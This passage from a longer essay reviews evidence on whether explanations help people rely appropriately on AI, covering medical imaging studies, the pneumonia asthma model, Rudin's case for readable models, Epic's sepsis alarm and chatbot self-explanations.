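Much of the evidence that other forms of explanation work better consists of people's opinions. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 33 participants, mostly doctors with a few medical students, rated eight kinds of explanation for chest X-rays on a five-point scale. They found heat maps (2.73) harder to understand than no explanation at all (3.24). Their favourite was a box drawn round the suspected disease with a written report (4.18). The review also describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts rated counterfactual images above two kinds of heat map for understanding, trust and satisfaction.

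But people can like an explanation that misleads them. Wagner and Schlippe also showed participants one right and one wrong AI diagnosis with each explanation format, and across all formats, half of the participants trusted the wrong ones. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses, but even with the favourite format, 32% of diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Each format was tested on only a few X-rays, so some of the difference between formats may come from how hard those X-rays were.

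One advantage of written reports, in principle, is that a doctor can check their statements. One example in Wagner and Schlippe's paper pairs a diagnosis of atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung, with a report that describes air outside the lung and doesn't mention atelectasis. An attentive doctor could spot that mismatch without looking at the X-ray.

Better evidence comes from experiments outside medicine that measured performance. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two by Chen and colleagues, in which non-experts classified short biographies or data about people. Explanations that highlighted the important inputs did not improve overall performance in either experiment, while showing similar examples improved it in both. This may be because examples give people new evidence about the case, whereas highlighting only directs them to evidence they already have. The result may not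 carry over to doctors, who have already seen many similar cases.

Explanations of any kind can also have opposing effects. In an online experiment with 200 people, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, measured how often participants gave up a correct judgement about a price because the AI disagreed. Explanations directly reduced this. But they also made participants think the AI more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and participants with these views gave up correct judgements more often. The researchers randomised who saw explanations but not how participants saw the AI, so the evidence for this indirect effect is weaker than the evidence for the direct one.

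*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction by showing participants the prediction first and then the explanation. When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy stayed at 33.67% after they saw the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The study found no sign that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule this out.

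Expertise probably also matters. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. Improving an explanation for specialists might therefore make it worse for patients using an app.

### Stating limitations and withholding predictions

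Developers could also tell people when a model is likely to fail. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this in explainable AI (XAI) with 418 members of the British public. Each participant judged 15 AI predictions about whether a skin mark was melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Every prediction came with a heat map and a score for how similar the image was to the images the model had learned from.

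Before starting, one group of participants saw no examples of the model's output, a second saw confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot. Only the fifth group differed reliably from the first in how well its ratings of individual predictions matched the model's performance, and even that result depended on how performance was measured. The warning's own effect is less clear. The fairest comparison is with the fourth group, which saw the same kinds of example without the warning, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two.

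Ventura and colleagues conclude that people's experience of the model mattered more than what they read beforehand. Their main evidence is that which set of 15 cases participants saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far their trust in individual predictions was from the model's actual performance, while the introduction they read explained about 3%. But the set could explain that much even if nobody learned anything from the cases. If everyone rated every prediction at 70%, they would be 10 points out on a set where the model was 60% accurate and 20 points out on a set where it was 90% accurate, so the set would explain all the variation. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which suggests that participants noticed the model's quality only a little. Their trust also did not reliably get closer to the model's performance over the 15 cases.

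A more drastic option is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 clinicians in nine US states, again with patients in respiratory failure. On the conditions the model tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the correct treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with its predictions. Another group saw a message leaving the decision to them instead of a prediction. This restored part of the lost accuracy, but these clinicians missed needed treatments more often than clinicians working without AI.

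The clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a hint that nothing was wrong, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that the hidden prediction could be either positive or negative. The increase was largest among those who had not used AI at work before. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, leaving a condition untreated may do more harm than treating one the patient doesn't have.

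The experiment also gave the method an advantage it would not have in a hospital. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so they could withhold every wrong prediction and only a few right ones. A working system would have to rely on something like the model's confidence. In Chapagai and colleagues' tests, confidence was the most reliable sign of an error, but it still missed many errors.

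## Two hospital models: one fault found by reading the model, one by testing it

Jabbour and colleagues planted the faults in their experiments, so they knew where to look, which hospitals and developers usually don't. Two models built for real hospitals had serious unintended faults. One predicted deaths from pneumonia, and researchers found its fault by reading a simpler model trained for the same task. The other was a sepsis alarm, and outsiders found its fault by testing it when it was already running in hundreds of US hospitals. The two cases support different views of what justifies relying on an opaque model.

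### Asthma and the risk of death

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up a weight for each input.

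The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a model ranks patients. The curve plots the share of deaths the model correctly flags against the share of survivors it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two patients who died scored 30 and 8, and three who survived scored 10, 5 and 2. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The patient who died has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all would not change the AUC.

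The researchers decided that the neural networks, though accurate, were too risky to use on patients because of a problem they found in another of the project's models. That model was a less accurate list of if-then rules that people could read. One rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to treat at home would have withheld that care from them.

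Developers normally check a model on held-out data, cases set aside before training. Here, the faulty model would have scored better than a correct one, because the held-out patients had received the same intensive care. Suppose that of 100 held-out patients with asthma, five died but 20 would have died at home. A model that gives each of them a 5% risk has an average squared error of 0.0475. A model that gives them 20%, the figure a doctor needs when deciding whether to send them home, has an error of 0.07 and looks worse. Testing on more held-out patients wouldn't reveal the problem, and neither would data from another hospital that also sends people with asthma to intensive care.

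Nobody saw the neural networks make this mistake, but the researchers inferred that the networks must have learned the pattern because the less accurate rules had. They knew how to correct it, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they worried that there might be similar errors they didn't know about. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then treat pregnancy as a reason to send someone home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight and change it, so they chose that method despite its lower accuracy.

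### A model that doctors can edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more accurate kind of readable model, called a GA2M. They trained it on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested it on 4,352 others. If *p* is the probability of death, the model calculates

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + the sum of *f*(*x*) over single inputs + the sum of *g*(*x*, *y*) over selected pairs of inputs.

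Here *b* is a baseline, and each *f* or *g* is a graph that a person can look at. The pneumonia model has 46 graphs for single inputs, such as age or temperature, and ten for pairs. With a baseline risk of 10%, the total for an average patient is about −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. An otherwise average patient with both has a total of at least about −0.85, which means a risk of at least about 30%.

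The asthma graph again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. An expert can set the graph to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the rest of the model. Leaving the rest unchanged avoids the problem in the invented hiring example, where deleting "women's" and refitting the model shifted some of the penalty to "softball". But inputs that often accompany asthma, perhaps wheezing, might still account for part of the effect.

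Caruana and colleagues also found problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspect the reason was again that those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph looked odd, and they found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever compiled the data had entered normal rates as zero. Risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86. They suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and its effects on health insurance, and that the second may occur because doctors treat people over 85 differently, or may not be real. They could see from the graphs what to investigate, but not which explanation was right.

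They also compared the AUC of several methods on two tasks, predicting pneumonia deaths and predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Method | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Single-input graphs only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests (many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
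| LogitBoost (many small models added together) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA2M was at least as accurate as the methods that people can't read, or only negligibly less accurate. Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which makes the networks roughly as accurate as the GA2M.

The GA2M kept its accuracy on the second task but became much harder to read, with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 graphs. Caruana and colleagues showed the predictions for three patients, each with the six graphs that had raised that patient's risk most, and did not try to examine every graph. A list of the graphs that raised risk most would have left out the asthma error, because asthma lowered the predicted risk and would have ranked near the bottom.

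### Rudin's case for readable models

In a talk on the pneumonia study, Caruana (2017) said that even a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, would be unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, similarly argues that for decisions about bail, parole and medical treatment, developers should build models people can read instead of building opaque ones and adding explanations.

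Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations because they can't be completely faithful. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be a readable replacement for it. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, users don't know whether the case in front of them is in the other 10%. Even an explanation that always predicts the model's output may give the wrong reason for it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the approximation could use race as a proxy for them even if COMPAS didn't use race.

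She also argues that judges may struggle to adjust a COMPAS score correctly. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and judges are supposed to account for that themselves. A judge who can't see the formula may not know that the charge is missing, and even a judge who knows can't easily tell how much it should change the score. This is a good reason to show operators at least which inputs a model uses. Seeing the inputs doesn't guarantee that they will adjust the score well, as the allocators at Tapestry showed when they overruled a rule they could read.

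Long questionnaires also give staff more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of completed forms will contain at least one.

Rudin compares COMPAS with a model made by a program called CORELS. It predicts an arrest within two years if someone is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

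share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules.

If *λ* is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to find the best one in under a minute. On data from Broward County in Florida, its three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

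This comparison is a strong argument against buying COMPAS, but it provides little evidence about neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that people could probably interpret it if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that courts gained no accuracy from a long, secret questionnaire.

She argues more broadly that readable models need not be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, she reports, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, but being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data and make better predictions. Caruana and colleagues' table supports her claim. The 1990s figures of 0.86 and 0.77 show that the loss of accuracy can still be large if the only readable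 methods available are poor.

Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in accuracy for images and that interpretability is harder to define for them. She thinks developers can still build some interpretability into the model without losing accuracy. That would be more useful than adding a heat map afterwards, but it is a weaker kind of interpretability than being able to read three rules.

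She suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The second seems easier to defend because it would produce evidence on whether readable models are as accurate as opaque ones, without assuming the answer.

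### An alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that can damage the organs. About one in three patients who die in a hospital has sepsis, according to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health system. Early treatment saves lives, but early sepsis is hard to recognise. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, developed a model that calculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and can alert staff.

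Epic built its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hospitals could easily switch the model on because it was part of software they already had. Epic told customers it was highly accurate, but nobody had published an independent check. A hospital that trusted the model's alarms because it trusted Epic's record software had little of what Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust in those alarms.

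In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan published an external validation, meaning a test on patients from outside the developer's data. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan researchers found 0.63. With the alarm set to go off at a score of 6 or more, their results were:

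| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alarm caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of its alerts were right (its positive predictive value). *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), an editorial published with the results, gives the same two figures. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they re-examined patients at every alert, looking for sepsis that would develop within four hours, they would have needed 109 examinations per case.

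An alarm is most useful when doctors haven't already acted. Of the 843 sepsis cases the alarm caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* says that the tool identified 7% of the sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, but 183 is 7% of all 2,552 cases. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 missed cases received timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 that did not. The alarm therefore caught about 21% of the cases in which treatment was late. These counts don't show whether alerts prompted any of the timely treatment.

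### Predicting what doctors already suspected

Epic and the Michigan researchers reported different figures mainly because they measured different things. Singh told Malcom that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had treated the moment a clinician intervened as the moment sepsis began. The model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. The Michigan researchers used a definition of sepsis closer to that of US health authorities and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened.

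A later study of 77,000 adults at Michigan examined this timing more closely. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), the model appears accurate if researchers include predictions made after patients have received tests or treatment for sepsis. But a doctor who orders those tests already suspects sepsis, so an alarm that reacts to the order can score well without giving the doctor new information.

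As with the asthma error, clinicians' actions had become part of the data, and learning them would have improved the model's score on similar data. Epic's own tests did not reveal the fault because they used the same definition of sepsis as the training data. The Michigan researchers found it by changing the definition and the timing. Adding more patients alone would not have been enough.

The first Epic model was a form of logistic regression, the type of model the pneumonia researchers chose because they could read it, but hospitals couldn't inspect it because Epic kept it secret. If Epic had published the weights, an outside doctor might have noticed that antibiotic orders were among the inputs and asked whether the alarm was reacting to treatment doctors had already ordered instead of warning them. Reading the weights would not have revealed the problem with the billing codes or how much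 accuracy the alarm would lose in practice.

Epic disputed the findings. It said the researchers had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms, had not adjusted the model to their own patients, and had defined sepsis differently from Epic. The first objection applies to the number of alerts but not to the AUC, which covers every threshold. The second is more serious, because refitting the weights to local patients could improve the ranking. On the third, Singh agreed that the definitions differed and that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considered Michigan's definition more useful to hospitals and patients.

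Epic also said that the system had helped to save thousands of lives, and cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where using it was associated with a 4% drop in deaths among sepsis patients. Deaths are a more important measure than AUC, and a weak predictor could still save lives if it made staff more watchful. However, the association doesn't show that the system caused the drop.

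Results at other hospitals varied widely, with AUCs in earlier validations ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters that investigated why performance differed between nine hospitals. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the alarm on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. Within a six-hour window, it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

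### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic also made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders and adopted Sepsis-3, a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. The company says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model.

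Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set the alarm at each to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
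| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case that develops within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The old model's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one did better at every site. The new model was still fairly accurate when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. In another evaluation in 2026, covering 31,951 hospital stays, the AUC was 0.86 and there were about six false alerts for every true one.

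The new alarm is much better, but a hospital still can't use another hospital's results to predict how well it will perform. A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three sites. The model also can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

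The test has a limitation similar to the original fault. It counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians order a culture and antibiotics. If clinicians and the model both missed a case, the test would count the patient as free of sepsis and the model as correct. The alarm was also in use during the study, so an alert could have prompted the orders that made it look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced, which is some evidence that the second problem was small.

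The new version also bears on Rudin's claim about accuracy. Epic replaced logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees and is much harder to read, and performance improved at every site. But Epic also changed the definition of sepsis and the inputs, and hospitals tuned the new model to their own patients, so any of these changes could explain the improvement. Wong and colleagues note that studies of some research systems, including the deep-learning model COMPOSER, have reported still better results, though not in a direct comparison on the same patients. A fair test would compare Epic's new model with a readable one trained with the same definition, inputs and local data. Rudin's milder proposal would have required Epic to publish such a readable model. Until someone does, her claim is well supported for the pneumonia data but unproven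 for sepsis.

### Relying on what works

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine, whether an AI system works should matter more than whether anyone can explain it. We expect a structural engineer to explain why a bridge will stand, because engineers understand the causes well, but doctors often don't know why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood.

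London adds that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons once favoured radical mastectomy over less drastic operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that this was false. A doctor's judgement can also be opaque, since it often rests on associations that the doctor can't fully state, and a computer model is at least easier to test and improve. London calls a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice", because patients could die if a hospital chose a less accurate model so that people could read it.

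Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of when such reliance is justified, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, people can have good reason to believe a system's results if there is evidence from outside the algorithm that it is reliable, even if nobody can follow its calculations.

They also argue that making a system transparent only shifts the problem of trust from the system to its explanation. Suppose a second program, P, produces a heat map or decision tree to show how an opaque algorithm, A, works. A doctor who relies on P needs some reason to believe that P describes A correctly. If P is opaque too, the doctor is no better off, and would need the same kind of reason to trust a third program that explained P.

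This is a good argument against trusting post-hoc explanations just because they look plausible, and Rudin would agree with much of it. It doesn't apply to the GA2M, because the model's graphs are the calculation itself, so nobody needs a separate reason to believe that the asthma graph matches what the model does with asthma. The argument therefore doesn't refute Rudin's main proposal, at least for problems that a readable model can handle.

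Durán and Jongsma think that a system's reliability can justify believing its result, but that acting on the result also requires judging what is desirable for the patient. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, and they focus on this gap between justified belief and justified action. With the pneumonia model, for example, a doctor could correctly believe that few patients with asthma die under the usual care and still be wrong to send one home.

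### Faults that testing misses and faults that reading misses

The comparison with drugs sets a demanding standard. A randomised trial compares what happens to patients who are given a drug with what happens to those who aren't, whereas an AUC only measures how well a model ranks patients. An alarm with an AUC of 0.90 might save nobody if doctors had already noticed the same patients, and even the 2026 validation did not measure whether the new version reduced deaths. London's argument therefore supports using opaque models that have passed careful tests of their practical benefits, but not installing one in hundreds of hospitals based only on the developer's claims.

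The pneumonia researchers had the wrong test. Their data showed how many people died under the usual care, but they needed to know what would happen if some of those people stayed at home. Testing on held-out data did not reveal the difference. A randomised trial could have revealed it by sending some patients with asthma home and counting the deaths. The researchers found the fault by reading a rule, before it could hurt anyone. This seems to me the best argument for readable models in medicine, and it holds even if operators never look at them.

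Reading a model to find its faults failed in practice at 4,000 graphs, and it is harder still with a large neural network or the language models behind chatbots. It also depends on what the reader knows. The asthma rule stood out because doctors already knew it was wrong, but even the researchers could only guess why risk jumped at 86. As in London's mastectomy example, an expert who "corrects" a surprising graph may be replacing a true pattern with a plausible theory. Someone should therefore also test the edited model on data that can show whether the correction was right.

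Researchers found the asthma rule while comparing models, before any hospital used them. Singh, who had access to tens of thousands of records, investigated the sepsis alarm after being asked to chair a committee overseeing machine learning at Michigan's health system. Neither discovery began with a doctor questioning a prediction about a particular patient.

Bedside staff did notice one problem, and Michigan paused the alarm in April 2020 after nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) describes the pause and shows that the nurses' reports coincided with a real increase. Across 24 hospitals, the share of patients triggering alerts each day rose from 9% in the third week before the first COVID-19 case to 21% in the third week after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer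 patients.

The nurses could tell that there were too many alerts without knowing how the model worked, and their complaints got it switched off. But the study did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so more alerts did not necessarily mean a worse model. Accuracy is much harder to judge from the bedside. On average, eight alerts from the old model at Michigan would identify one case of sepsis, and eight patients flagged by the new model at Emory would include two. A nurse would struggle to notice that difference over a few shifts, and would be even less likely to count the patients the model missed.

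## Chatbots that explain their own answers

The language models behind chatbots contain billions of numbers, and nobody can read these models the way Caruana and colleagues read their asthma graph. Yet a chatbot gives fluent reasons for almost any answer, often unprompted. An operator who reads those reasons may feel that the system is no longer opaque.

### Where the reasons come from

A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is, given all the text so far, then choosing one and repeating the process. It produces both "The answer is B" and the explanation that follows in this way. The explanation has to fit the text before it, including the answer, but nothing in the procedure requires it to match the calculation that led to B.

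For their research on chatbot users in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) needed explanations for both the right and the wrong answer to each of 12 questions. They asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct, then why the wrong one was correct, and got a usable paragraph each time. One argued, wrongly, that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

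In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) told models how sure to sound. Asked about a moving cart that hits another cart and sticks to it, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the two then have the same velocity. The instruction to sound unsure led it to add, as a reason for doubt, that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible when they are stuck together.

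A chatbot's explanation of its own answer can still be useful. Kim and colleagues treat such an explanation as an account of why the answer is correct, not of why the model gave it. If a chatbot cites a tax rule, an accountant can look up the rule and see whether it applies, however the chatbot reached its answer. But the explanation is weak evidence about the system itself, including whether it would have given a woman a different answer.

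Reasoning models complicate this because they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer, since the model takes it as input when writing what follows. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

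### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and in nine of those the person ended up agreeing with it. The researchers found that explanations, links to sources and contradictions affected whether people relied on an answer.

They then tested these features on 308 US adults. Each answered eight yes/no questions with help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose responses the researchers had prepared. Theta was right half the time, but participants did not know this. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta and what share of their final answers were correct.

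| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, participants agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

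Explanations increased agreement by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. When Theta gave explanations without sources, participants rated its right and wrong answers as about equally well justified (5.52 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale). Explanations also made participants less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, 65% of participants wrote one if it gave only the answer, compared with 28% if it added an explanation.

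Sources had a better effect, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing agreement with wrong ones, because they gave participants something to check the answer against, much as the gauges did in Skitka's flight task. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so the links may not explain all of this difference. The links also led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which a chatbot's links often don't.

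Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil, for example, gave its population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that these explanations refuted, although noticing the problem required only careful reading and, for Brazil, a simple division. They agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers that had consistent explanations, but the contradictions arose naturally, so something else about those three questions might account for the difference.

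### The model's confidence and the user's

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. The probability of the answer it gives tends to be higher when that answer is right, so a low probability could warn users that the answer is doubtful. Steyvers and colleagues note that chatbots do not usually display these probabilities, so users have to judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be correct.

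The researchers tested how well people can judge whether a chatbot's answer is right. They showed 122 participants answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, all now old, with the explanations the models normally gave. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers then compared these estimates with the models' own probabilities using the AUC, a measure of how well each set ranked right answers above wrong ones.

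| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (small version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Participants' estimates | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so participants learned little from the explanations about which answers to believe. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right. This overestimate may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and people used to more accurate chatbots would naturally expect them to do better.

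In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths. Longer ones made them more confident that the answer was right but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were also less confident when the explanation said "I am not sure" and more confident when it said "I am sure." Steyvers and colleagues used these responses to simulate a chatbot whose wording matched its internal probability, and found that people would have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

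But the simulation did not improve the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most knew too little to find the right option when they doubted the model's answer. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A reliable "I am not sure" is more useful to someone who can act on it, such as a doctor who can order another test.

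The confidence a chatbot states in its response may also be much less reliable than its internal probability. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed with AI teammates. For some questions, the players gave their own answer, saw two AI suggestions with confidence scores and explanations, and then settled on a final answer. When the players and the AI disagreed, using the AI's score to choose between their answers worked about as well as tossing a coin. One system was 93% confident that carbon was midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, but the correct answer was nitrogen.

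### An experiment in which explanations helped

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more favourable effect. In its experiment, 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars judged whether 16 asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each person saw photographs, specifications and a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that the model was correct on 75% of them.

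Half of the participants also read the model's explanation. Separately, half saw two extra verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8% to 63.9% among people without the extra verdicts, and from 63.1% to 66.9% among people with them. The overall effect of explanations was barely statistically significant.

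Mishra and colleagues call the share of correct decisions "appropriate reliance", but people can improve it just by following a fairly accurate system more often. Explanations raised the share of right verdicts that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong verdicts they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but this fall was not significant. In 100 decisions with 75 right verdicts and 25 wrong ones, the first change adds about 3.5 correct decisions and the second removes about 0.6. All four groups would have done better by accepting every verdict, which would have made 75% of their decisions correct.

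Explanations may have made people less likely to reject wrong verdicts, even though the fall wasn't statistically significant. The experiment included far fewer wrong verdicts than right ones, and its confidence interval includes a fall of about eight points. Mishra and colleagues warn against reading their result as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

The explanations might have helped slightly. In this experiment, they increased agreement with the model about twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong, and the same was true of Kim and colleagues' explanations without sources. Neither team reports a significant difference between the two increases. A larger experiment could show whether explanations have a small benefit or just increase agreement regardless of whether the model is right.

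The results for the two extra verdicts are a clearer warning about showing people more of a model's workings. When both extra verdicts agreed, seeing them raised participants' acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut their rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made no difference. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had ensured that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which might make the same mistake twice.

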